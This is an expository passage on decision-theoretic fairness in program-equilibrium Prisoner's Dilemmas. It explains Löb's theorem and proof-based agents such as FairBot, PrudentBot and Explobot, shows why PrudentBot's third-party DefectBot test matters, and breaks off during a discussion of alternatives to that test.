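# Fair and unfair Prisoner's Dilemmas: when an agent may base cooperation on predicted behaviour in other dilemmas

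## What does it mean to call a Prisoner's Dilemma fair?

In decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, a problem is fair when an agent's reward depends on what the agent does and not on what kind of agent it is. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. It looks fair because its rules are just a table of payoffs. Fairness is harder to judge when the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can then base its move on almost anything, including what its opponent will do in this game, what its opponent would do in another game against another player, or whether its opponent's code contains a particular word. Rewarding an opponent for a word in its code looks like favouritism, unlike rewarding it for cooperating. It is less clear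 whether a program can fairly reward or punish its opponent for how it would behave in a different dilemma.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both testify than if they both keep quiet.

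Stripped of the story, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). With the payoffs used here, your own coming first in each cell, the table is:

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| You play C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You play D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the four numbers matters to the basic argument. If your opponent cooperates, defecting earns you 3 instead of 2. If your opponent defects, defecting earns you 1 instead of 0. So defecting earns you more either way. The same reasoning applies to your opponent, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 2 each by cooperating.

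That argument compares your two moves while holding your opponent's move fixed. This is reasonable in an ordinary one-shot game, because your opponent can't see what you are about to choose. In the source-code game, the players are programs that each receive the other's code as input and then output C or D once. There is still no second round and no reputation to protect, but your opponent's move can now depend on what your code shows about your move, so holding it fixed is no longer reasonable.

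People have studied this set-up since the 1980s, when Ken Binmore imagined players who exchange their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) before the game begins. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the history from there. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two copies get 2 each. If one player edits their copy so that it defects, the other program defects against it, and the edited version gets at most 1. Self-interested players therefore have no reason to switch programs, and they can cooperate even in a single round. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and criticise it as brittle, because two CliqueBots that encode programs as numbers in different ways will defect against each other.

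Two much simpler programs serve as reference points: CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, whatever their input. Because an opponent can't influence either program's choice, the standard argument for defection applies in full. Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 against CooperateBot, and 1 rather than 0 against DefectBot.

### Prediction as proof

To respond to its opponent's move, a program has to predict it. The obvious method is to run the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by having their programs search instead for a proof, in a fixed formal system, that the opponent will make a certain move. The programs then act on whether such a proof exists.

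The formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs, statements and proofs can all be encoded as numbers, so a claim such as "program X returns C when given the code of program Y", written X(Y) = C, becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. The symbol □ (the "box") stands for provability, so □p means that p has a proof in PA. Since □p is itself a statement about numbers, PA can prove statements about what PA can prove, which lets one program reason about another program's search for proofs.

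By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PA+1 is the stronger system that results from adding this consistency claim as an axiom, written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so that the axiom reads "PA does not prove a contradiction". The difference matters even for DefectBot. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, since DefectBot's code has one line. But PA cannot prove that there is *no* PA proof of DefectBot cooperating, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that falsehood, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 can prove it, because its extra axiom implies that PA never proves both a statement and its negation, and PA does prove that DefectBot defects. Any program that waits for a proof of its opponent's cooperation will therefore wait forever when it plays DefectBot, but proving this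 requires PA+1.

The last piece of machinery is Löb's theorem. In symbols:

If PA ⊢ (□p → p), then PA ⊢ p.

The turnstile ⊢ means "proves". Löb's theorem is that PA can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only when it can already prove p. This is counterintuitive, because the implication seems to assert only that PA's proofs are reliable, so one would expect PA to prove it for every p. Gödel's result is the case where p is a contradiction, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing that PA is consistent.

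The standard proof is short. Assume that PA proves □p → p, and construct a self-referring statement q that PA proves equivalent to "if q has a proof, then p":

q ↔ (□q → p).

1. Suppose q has a proof. Then PA also proves □q → p, since that is equivalent to q. A proof of q is something PA can check, so PA proves □q as well. From these two, PA proves p. All of this reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA ⊢ □q → □p.
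2. Combine this with the assumption that PA ⊢ □p → p. The result is PA ⊢ □q → p.
3. But □q → p is equivalent to q, so PA has now proved q. Hence PA proves □q, and with step 2 it proves p.

Löb's theorem can lead programs to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. ("Fair" has its everyday meaning here, not the technical one below.) When FairBot plays itself, let p be the statement that it cooperates. Its code guarantees that if PA proves p, then p is true, which is □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p, so the program finds the proof and both sides cooperate. Without the theorem, mutual defection might have seemed equally likely. Cooperation reached this way is called Löbian cooperation.

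FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It therefore treats an opponent whose behaviour PA cannot settle like a known defector. No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of FairBot that stops at some maximum proof length works if the limit is high enough, because logicians have proved bounded forms of Löb's theorem too.

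### A technical sense of "fair"

The word "fair" entered this literature through a long debate over Newcomb's Problem. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses a version in which a near-perfect Predictor offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expects the agent to take only box B, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The Predictor has made its forecast and left before the agent chooses. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best causal consequences, which here means taking both boxes, since the contents of box B can no longer change. Agents who follow this theory get $1,000, while those who take only box B get $1,000,000.

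In defence of causal decision theory, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will of course get rich. On this view the game is rigged against rational agents, so losing it doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

Yudkowsky replies that a rigged game would look different. Suppose the Predictor hates followers of some decision theory Q. At 7 a.m. it checks whether you are one of them, and if you are, it leaves box B empty, so you can't get the million whatever you would choose. In Newcomb's Problem, the Predictor doesn't care how you reach your choice. An agent that takes only box B because it always picks the alphabetically first option would still get the million.

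He calls a problem "decision-determined" when the mechanism that produces the payoffs depends only on the agent's decisions, and not on other facts about it such as its age, name, genes or method of reasoning. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent's decision affects the payoff at two points, when the Predictor fills or doesn't fill box B and when the agent picks its boxes, and nothing else about the agent affects it directly. The mechanism can involve chance, since a Predictor that is right 90% of the time still gives the same odds to every agent who makes the same choice.

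The condition applies to the mechanism that determines outcomes, so it is not enough that the same choice has always brought the same result. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who has taken A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken B was ill for a month. But people with one genotype would be ill for only a day after taking B, and by coincidence none of them has ever taken it. The outcomes therefore depended on genes all along, although no past case had revealed it.

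Newcomb's Problem, as Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, fails the test. Nozick specified in a footnote that the Predictor leaves box B empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only box B because of a coin toss therefore does worse than one that makes the same choice by thinking it over. Most later versions omit this clause.

*Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a shorter definition, calling a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to each situation. For example, a problem is fair if it pays $10 to any agent that chooses X and nothing to any agent that chooses Y. It is unfair if it pays the $10 only to an agent that chose X *because* X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing to one that chose X because it wanted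 the money.

Fairness in this sense requires that the same choices always earn the same rewards, whether or not those rewards are morally just. A problem that fines every agent $1,000 whatever it does is fair, while a problem that gives money to the deserving poor is unfair if the payout depends on who they are. The condition makes comparisons between decision theories meaningful. If agents using one theory earn less than others on a fair problem, the theory's defenders can't blame a bias against it, because those agents must have made worse choices.

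### Why the payoff table is not enough

The payoff table of 3, 2, 1 and 0 easily passes any such test. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer orthonormal would call it a "fair environment", meaning a function that takes the players' actions and returns their payoffs, using nothing else about the players. If a problem had one agent and no predictors, a fair environment would be enough to make it fair.

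Newcomb's Problem shows what goes wrong once somebody else is making predictions. Treat the Predictor as a second player with two moves, filling box B or leaving it empty. The agent's payoffs then fit in a table of their own:

| | Predictor fills box B | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a fair environment. Two other games share it, one in which the Predictor penalizes Q-theorists and Nozick's, in which the Predictor penalizes agents who decide by flipping a coin. All three games have these four payoffs and differ only in how the Predictor picks its column.

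The same holds for programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an opponent scans your code for the comment "friend", cooperates if it finds the comment, and defects otherwise. If two versions of CooperateBot are identical except that one contains the comment, both cooperate, but the one with the comment earns 2 and the other earns 0. Two such versions of DefectBot would earn 3 and 1. All these payoffs come from the fair table, yet a program earns two more points for the same action if it contains a comment that doesn't affect its behaviour.

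People do write such programs. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview with Caspar Oesterheld about games between programs, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament connected with the forecasting site Manifold. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it, and defected if they didn't. Filan doubts that this strategy makes sense on careful thought, but allows that such crude checks may be better than nothing when a program has little computing power to understand its opponent. So an unfair player need not be malicious or even foolish. CliqueBot is also unfair, since it defects against programs that behave exactly as it does if their text is different.

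A definition of a fair Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has to restrict the other player as well as the payoff table. The simplest restriction would let the other player respond only to your predicted move in the present game. That would exclude the comment-reader and CliqueBot, but it might also exclude too much, which is the difficulty orthonormal's question raises.

### Four test cases

orthonormal asked on LessWrong how one might formally define a fair problem, having found no such definition in the existing literature. The post jokes that the question comes about a decade late. If the decade runs from the work on proof-based agents in 2014, that would place it in the mid-2020s. It offers four cases that a good definition ought to sort correctly.

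Newcomb's Problem should count as fair, whether the predictor (here called Omega) is infallible or subject to 1% random noise. If Omega errs one time in a hundred, taking only box B is worth $990,000 on average and taking both boxes is worth $11,000. The noise changes these averages, but they are still the same for every agent.

In the second case, Omega fills box B if it predicts that the player *consciously endorses* taking one box, whatever the player will actually do. orthonormal counts this as unfair. A player who sincerely endorses taking one box but misreads the instructions and takes both leaves with $1,001,000, while a player who takes only box B on a whim, without endorsing anything, gets an empty box. Yudkowsky had already ruled out this kind of case in 2010 by stipulating that a "decision" means the act you end up performing, whatever you resolved along the way. He illustrates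 the difference with a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station, and who thought this was permissible as long as he intended to buy gas when he turned in.

The third case is again a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player bases its move on the other's predicted actions, both in the present game and in *other* dilemmas that are themselves fair. This should count as fair. An example is PrudentBot, a program from the 2014 paper that cooperates with you only if it can prove both that you will cooperate with it and that you would defect against DefectBot.

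In the last case, the players again use predictions about other dilemmas, but those dilemmas are unfair, and orthonormal wants this one to count as unfair too. In the example, BlueEyedBot attempts Löbian cooperation only with agents that have blue eyes. MetaBlueEyedBot never checks eye color itself, but attempts Löbian cooperation only with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot.

The older definitions match orthonormal's verdicts on Newcomb's Problem and conscious endorsement, but neither draws the line orthonormal wants between the Prisoner's Dilemmas against PrudentBot and MetaBlueEyedBot. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper lets a mechanism refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point in the problem. PrudentBot's opponent never plays DefectBot, and MetaBlueEyedBot's opponent never plays BlueEyedBot, so the rule, read literally, excludes both dilemmas. The looser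 2017 definition allows payoffs to depend on the agent's policy, which surely includes how it would act against DefectBot or BlueEyedBot, so a literal reading allows both.

Drawing the line there makes a dilemma's fairness depend on whether the dilemmas its players think about are fair, and those may contain players who think about further dilemmas. A workable definition has to stop this chain somewhere. It also has to include a reason why a program may legitimately use the result of a check against DefectBot but not the result of a check against BlueEyedBot.

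## How does PrudentBot use a prediction about another dilemma?

PrudentBot extends FairBot, the program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot considers only the game it is playing, and it cooperates with CooperateBot even though it would score more by defecting. To avoid this, PrudentBot also considers a game between its opponent and DefectBot.

### Two FairBots

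For any opponent X, FairBot follows this rule:

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

The rule makes FairBot unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so an opponent could exploit it only if PA proved something false.

The short proof that FairBot cooperates with itself uses one statement, p, for both players' moves. This works only because the two programs are identical, so Barasz and colleagues give a second proof that treats the players as separate programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

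1. PA ⊢ □B → A, and PA ⊢ □A → B. Both follow from the code, since each program cooperates if the other's cooperation has a proof.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □p → p, with "A and B" as p, so Löb's theorem applies.

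PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each program finds the proof it searches for and earns 2. Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a "Löbian circle", and it appears twice more in the analysis of PrudentBot.

No matching argument proves mutual defection. FairBot defects when its search fails, so a proof that FairBot defects would have to show that no proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. PA can't prove that a statement has no proof, because that would prove PA's own consistency.

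Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. Without a hint, all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. They reasoned that each program would wait for the other to commit, so both searches would run out and both programs would defect. Critch's theorem covers FairBots with a maximum proof length. Two of them defect if the limit is too small for any proof to fit, but they cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if their code and limits differ.

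The post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* makes the result easier to understand by giving an equivalent definition of FairBot, which it credits to James Payor. A player *betrays* its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. On this definition, a fair player cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent won't betray it. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. Betrayal involves defecting, so if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, there is also a proof that the opponent won't betray the fair player, and the fair player cooperates. When two fair players meet, each can use this reasoning to prove that the other won't betray it, so both cooperate. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, although proving that the two definitions are equivalent does.

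FairBots avoid CliqueBot's brittleness because they don't need to recognise each other's code. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his CliqueBot in BASIC while McAfee specified his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. Two FairBots written in those same two ways would cooperate. FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in systems that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems prove everything that PA proves, and the Löbian circle needs only PA.

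### What FairBot gives away

Against CooperateBot, FairBot quickly finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate, because CooperateBot's only line returns C. FairBot therefore cooperates and earns 2, though it could have earned 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues object that FairBot's cooperation does nothing to secure CooperateBot's, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway.

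Some readers will think this is a virtue, because a decent program shouldn't take advantage of one that trusts it blindly. Barasz and colleagues reply that this objection comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person. They give the example of a patient with a cold who would normally stay at home and infect nobody. The cold virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make the patient ill enough to need a hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Viruses very rarely do this. Formally, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus reliably cooperates by staying mild. The patient could "cooperate" in return by going out and infecting their friends, but nobody thinks the patient owes the virus this favour.

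The authors admit that the example is facetious, but their general point is serious. Nothing in nature marks which things are agents, and almost anything that doesn't respond to you can be called a CooperateBot if you describe it loosely enough. A program that rewards CooperateBots could therefore end up making concessions to inanimate objects. The LessWrong post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, written by co-author orthonormal, makes the same argument using the example of a rock that happened not to fall on you.

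The argument would be callous without two qualifications. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it would no longer be a CooperateBot, and bargaining with it might make sense. If you care about the other party's welfare, you may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, and then the payoffs no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument is convincing for viruses and rocks, and also for programs as long as the payoffs include everything the players care about, such as kindness towards a trusting partner.

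Exploiting CooperateBot can lower a program's score against other opponents. A commenter on the announcement described a family of programs called PsTitTatBot ("pseudo tit-for-tat"). Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level works out what its opponent would do against the level below, then does the same to that opponent. If an unexploitable program defects against CooperateBot, level 1 copies that defection, so the program defects against level 1, level 2 copies that, and so on. The program earns 1 at every level above 0. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so it earns 2 at every level.

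FairBot thus gains a point whenever it meets one of the higher levels and loses a point whenever it meets a plain CooperateBot. The better policy depends on which kind of opponent is more common. orthonormal accepted the example but was content to defect against the whole family unless the higher levels turned out to be more common than CooperateBots, which occur naturally.

### PrudentBot's two searches

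The aim was a program that keeps FairBot's good results and also defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

If either search fails, PrudentBot defects. In symbols, using PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot:

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D])

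The last part expresses "provable in PA+1" using a box that stands for provability in PA. A statement is provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves that it follows from PA's consistency.

The search in PA is the same test FairBot uses, and it protects PrudentBot from exploitation. The search in PA+1 is a third-party test, which checks how the opponent would act against an agent other than PrudentBot, in this case DefectBot. An opponent passes if it would defect against DefectBot, since its cooperation then depends on something about the other player. CooperateBot fails because it cooperates with everyone.

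By Theorem 3.2 of the paper, PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates mutually with itself and FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. As with FairBot, an opponent could therefore exploit it only if PA proved a false theorem.

PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects here, but PA can't, as with any program that cooperates only if it finds such a proof. The theorem doesn't list this case, but the proof that PrudentBot cooperates with itself depends on it.

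PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, so CooperateBot passes that test. But CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects against DefectBot unless PA+1 is inconsistent. PrudentBot's search for that proof fails, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3. Proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2, which adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

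*FairBot.* PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it proves that FairBot's search for DefectBot's cooperation will fail. FairBot therefore passes the third-party test. PA can confirm this too, since checking a finished proof is routine arithmetic, even when the proof uses an axiom that PA lacks. Once PA has confirmed it, the DefectBot condition drops out of PrudentBot's rule for this match, leaving

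PB(FairBot) = C ↔ □[FairBot(PB) = C].

Likewise, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if it can prove that PrudentBot cooperates with it. These two rules make up line 1 of the Löbian circle, and the remaining lines follow as before, so both programs cooperate.

*Another PrudentBot.* The DefectBot case showed that PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot passes its own third-party test. With that condition again met, each copy cooperates if PA proves that the other cooperates, and by Löb's theorem both do.

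### Why the DefectBot search needs a stronger system

Running both searches in PA would be simpler, but Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot would then stop cooperating with itself. The change would also cause other problems.

If PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed, and FairBot and PrudentBot would both cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot. PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, so it can't prove that either program ever defects against anyone. A PrudentBot that ran both searches in PA would therefore find no proof that FairBot or another copy of itself defects against DefectBot, and it would defect against both.

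A comment under the announcement by Barasz and colleagues states a general principle about modal agents, which are, roughly, programs that decide only by what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. If PA were inconsistent, such a program would make the same move against every opponent, because all its proof searches would succeed. Any move that PA can prove the program makes must be that fixed move. PA therefore can't prove that the program cooperates with one opponent and defects against another. A PrudentBot confined to PA would need proofs of both to cooperate, so it would behave like DefectBot against every modal agent.

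Moving the DefectBot search to PA+1 removes the difficulty, because PA+1 can prove that some proof searches in PA fail. The cooperation search can stay in PA, where it succeeds by Löb's theorem.

### PrudentBots that use different proof systems

FairBots that use different proof systems still cooperate with each other, but PrudentBots that do so may not. PrudentBot(a, b) denotes the version that searches in PA+a for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and in PA+b for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+0 is PA itself, so the standard version is PrudentBot(0, 1).

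PrudentBot(a, b) searches in PA+a for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and in PA+b for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot itself defects against DefectBot because PA+a doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. An opponent can prove this only in a system that proves PA+a is consistent. Two PrudentBots therefore cooperate exactly when each one's PA+b proves that the other's PA+a is consistent, which means each one's b must be greater than the other's a.

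| First program | Second program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot(0, 1) | PrudentBot(1, 2) | Both defect, since 1 does not exceed 1 |
| PrudentBot(0, 100) | PrudentBot(0, 1) | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot(0, 100) | PrudentBot(99, 1000) | Both cooperate, since 100 exceeds 99 |

Orthonormal recommended that PrudentBot keep using PA to search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, but use PA+N, for some large N, to search for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Using the weak system for the first search makes it easy for other agents to prove things about PrudentBot's behaviour, while using the strong system for the second lets PrudentBot recognise more of them as conditional cooperators. The change is safe because PrudentBot still cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. PrudentBot also still defects against CooperateBot, since no consistent extension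 of PA proves that CooperateBot defects against anyone.

The standard PrudentBot defects against some good partners. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, this program cooperates with itself and is unexploitable, and it defects against DefectBot. But PA+1 could prove that defection only by proving its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem, so PrudentBot defects. It also defects against a FairBot that searches in PA+1, for the same reason. PrudentBot would accept both programs if it searched in PA+2 for a proof that they defect against DefectBot. Searching in a stronger system would still exclude some programs, because for any N there are programs with N+1 nested layers of "PA proves that" which PA+N can't prove defect against DefectBot.

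Defecting against programs it can't verify also protects PrudentBot. Another commenter asked whether an "ImpudentBot" could defeat PrudentBot by making its analysis run forever. It couldn't, because a practical PrudentBot searches for proofs only up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none, so a program gains nothing by obscuring what it will do.

According to orthonormal, this default need not penalise opponents for being sophisticated. A sophisticated program can use much stronger systems for hard cases and still cooperate with PrudentBot, provided that it acts at once when a simple proof settles the matter. PrudentBot needs to predict only how the opponent would treat PrudentBot and DefectBot, not how it would treat anyone else.

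### The four programs against each other

The results so far are enough to fill in the table for a small tournament in which each program plays every program once, including a copy of itself. Each cell shows what the program on the left earns.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
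| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

PrudentBot comes first, one point ahead of FairBot, because it gets one more point from CooperateBot. Without CooperateBot in the tournament, the two would tie on 5. Like PrudentBot, DefectBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot, but it gets only 1 each from FairBot and PrudentBot, which cooperate conditionally.

Totals like these usually depend on which programs enter. If half the field were CooperateBots, for example, DefectBot would overtake FairBot. But PrudentBot's score is at least as high as any other program's in every column, so none of the other three can outscore it, however many copies of each of the four take part. This guarantee doesn't extend to other programs, as the higher levels of PsTitTatBot show.

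### The match that nobody plays

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, it searches for a proof of how FairBot would act against DefectBot, rather than simulating a match between them. DefectBot isn't part of the game, but whether PrudentBot finds the proof determines how many points FairBot earns in it.

CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, and PA proves that they will, but FairBot earns 2 and CooperateBot earns 0. Because both make the same move in the actual game, the two-point difference comes entirely from PrudentBot's prediction about how each would play against DefectBot.

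The program that scans for the comment "friend" produces the same gap between two versions of CooperateBot. But adding or deleting a comment wouldn't change PrudentBot's response to either version, because its third-party test depends on what the opponent would do. The test looks for defection against DefectBot, which is also the better choice in that imagined game, since defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

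If you entered CooperateBot, it would cooperate with PrudentBot and score 0. Making it defect in that match would raise its score only to 1. To earn 2, you would have to change what it would do against DefectBot, even if DefectBot had never entered the tournament. Barasz and colleagues also prove that programs of this kind cannot cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without some third-party test.

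## Could an agent do as well by looking only at the game it is in?

Banning third-party tests would be the simplest way to stop unfairness from spreading from one dilemma to another. Programs could then use only predictions about their opponent's move in the current game. FairBot already follows this rule, and it finished one point behind PrudentBot in the four-program tournament because it cooperates with CooperateBot. Under the ban, agents would lose that point unless a better program could win it without predicting how its opponent would play against DefectBot.

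Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0 can do as well. Rank 0 agents are those whose move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's move against them.

### Why FairBot and CooperateBot look the same

By Theorem 4.10, if X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Every rank-0 agent X has a formula φ(p) that is true exactly when X cooperates, where p is the statement "the opponent cooperates with X". In φ, p appears only inside the provability box □, because X acts on what is provable. FairBot's formula, for example, is φ(p) = □p. The proof takes five lines, where ⊤ is a trivially true statement and CB and FB are CooperateBot and FairBot.

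1. PA ⊢ [X(CB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤). PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so "the opponent cooperates" is equivalent to ⊤.
2. PA ⊢ [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(□[X(FB) = C]). FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with it, so that is what fills the blank.
3. PA ⊢ □[X(FB) = C]. By assumption there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, and PA can check it.
4. PA ⊢ φ(□[X(FB) = C]) ↔ φ(⊤). Line 3 makes the contents of the blank in line 2 a theorem, and PA proves any theorem equivalent to ⊤.
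5. PA ⊢ X(CB) = C. By lines 1, 2 and 4, X cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if it cooperates with FairBot, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot.

Line 4 uses a lemma that lets you swap two statements inside a modal formula if PA *proves* them equivalent. It isn't enough for both to be true. For example, PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, but replacing ⊤ with PA's consistency inside a box would turn the true statement "PA proves ⊤" into the false statement "PA proves its own consistency".

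FairBot's cooperation is conditional, but once PA can prove that X meets the condition, it can prove that FairBot cooperates, just as it can for CooperateBot. The two opponents differ only in what they would have done if X had been a different program, which a rank-0 agent cannot check.

X can't exploit the word "proves" in the theorem's assumption, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that X will. An X that cooperated without such a proof would earn 0. Searching for proofs in a stronger system doesn't help either, since "provable in PA+1" can be written using the box for PA, as in PrudentBot's rule. X also gains nothing by reasoning about its own move. Barasz and colleagues show that an agent whose formula also refers to its own move, inside boxes, still has rank 0, because an equivalent formula without the self-reference always exists.

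The simplest rank-0 agents are those with no box inside another box. According to a comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, any unexploitable agent of this kind must be equivalent to one of four: DefectBot, FairBot, an agent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and a version of FairBot that also requires PA to be consistent. This last agent doesn't cooperate with itself, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

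### Defecting when cooperation is too easy to prove

One attempt to get round the DefectBot test started from a worry about hypothetical matches. If the programs were real computers, an opponent that found DefectBot where it expected someone else might decide that investigating this anomaly mattered more than the dilemma. Its answer about DefectBot would then reveal little about how it plays normally. The proposed agent, which a commenter named Explobot, therefore considers only its own match. It uses a weak proof system W and a strong one S:

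- If W proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
- Otherwise, if S proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

The idea is that if even W can prove that an opponent cooperates, the opponent probably cooperates unconditionally. Explobot exploits CooperateBot, and it never cooperates with a defector unless S proves something false. It also cooperates with copies of itself if, for example, W is PA and S is PA+1. A copy cooperates only if its search in W fails, and PA can't prove that a search in PA fails, so neither copy defects at the first step. PA+1 can prove that the search fails, and it can then prove by Löbian reasoning that both copies cooperate.

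A commenter pointed out, however, that Explobot can cooperate with a FairBot that searches for proofs in a system T only if T proves that W is consistent, because T must prove that Explobot's search in W fails. If W is PA, this rules out cooperation with the ordinary FairBot, and both programs defect.

FairBots with stronger systems do no better, although the condition suggests that they might. Suppose a FairBot searching in T finds a proof that Explobot will cooperate. The FairBot then cooperates. Whatever axioms T has, W can prove this if it can check a finished proof, which a system much weaker than PA can do. Explobot therefore defects, which means that T has proved something false. If T proves only truths, the FairBot never finds its proof and defects, and so does Explobot. With unlimited searches, then, Explobot cooperates with no FairBot.

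With W as PA and S as PA+1, Explobot is a rank-0 modal agent, so by Theorem 4.10 it can't both defect against CooperateBot and reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. It fails to reach mutual cooperation with PrudentBot for the same reason. It earns 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against each of DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, the same as DefectBot earns. It does better than DefectBot only against another Explobot.

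Explobot's designer also suggested a version in which W and S use the same axioms, but S allows much longer proofs. This version has a better chance, because a FairBot with a high enough limit on proof length can check every proof that W might find and so establish that W's search fails. The resulting proof that both cooperate is too long for W, but S can find it. Theorem 4.10 doesn't exclude this, because it doesn't distinguish between proofs by length.

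But this Explobot would measure how hard it is to prove that its opponent cooperates, rather than whether the cooperation is conditional. Someone could pad CooperateBot with enough convoluted code to push the shortest proof of its cooperation beyond W's limit, and Explobot would then cooperate with it. The padded and plain versions always make the same move, but the padded one would earn 2 and the plain one 0. This is the same favouritism as rewarding a program for containing the comment "friend", so avoiding the third-party test this way makes the agent less fair than PrudentBot.

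### Imagining your own defection

A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, posted in March 2026, called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". On this view, PrudentBot should check whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot itself defected, and there is no reason to bring in another program.

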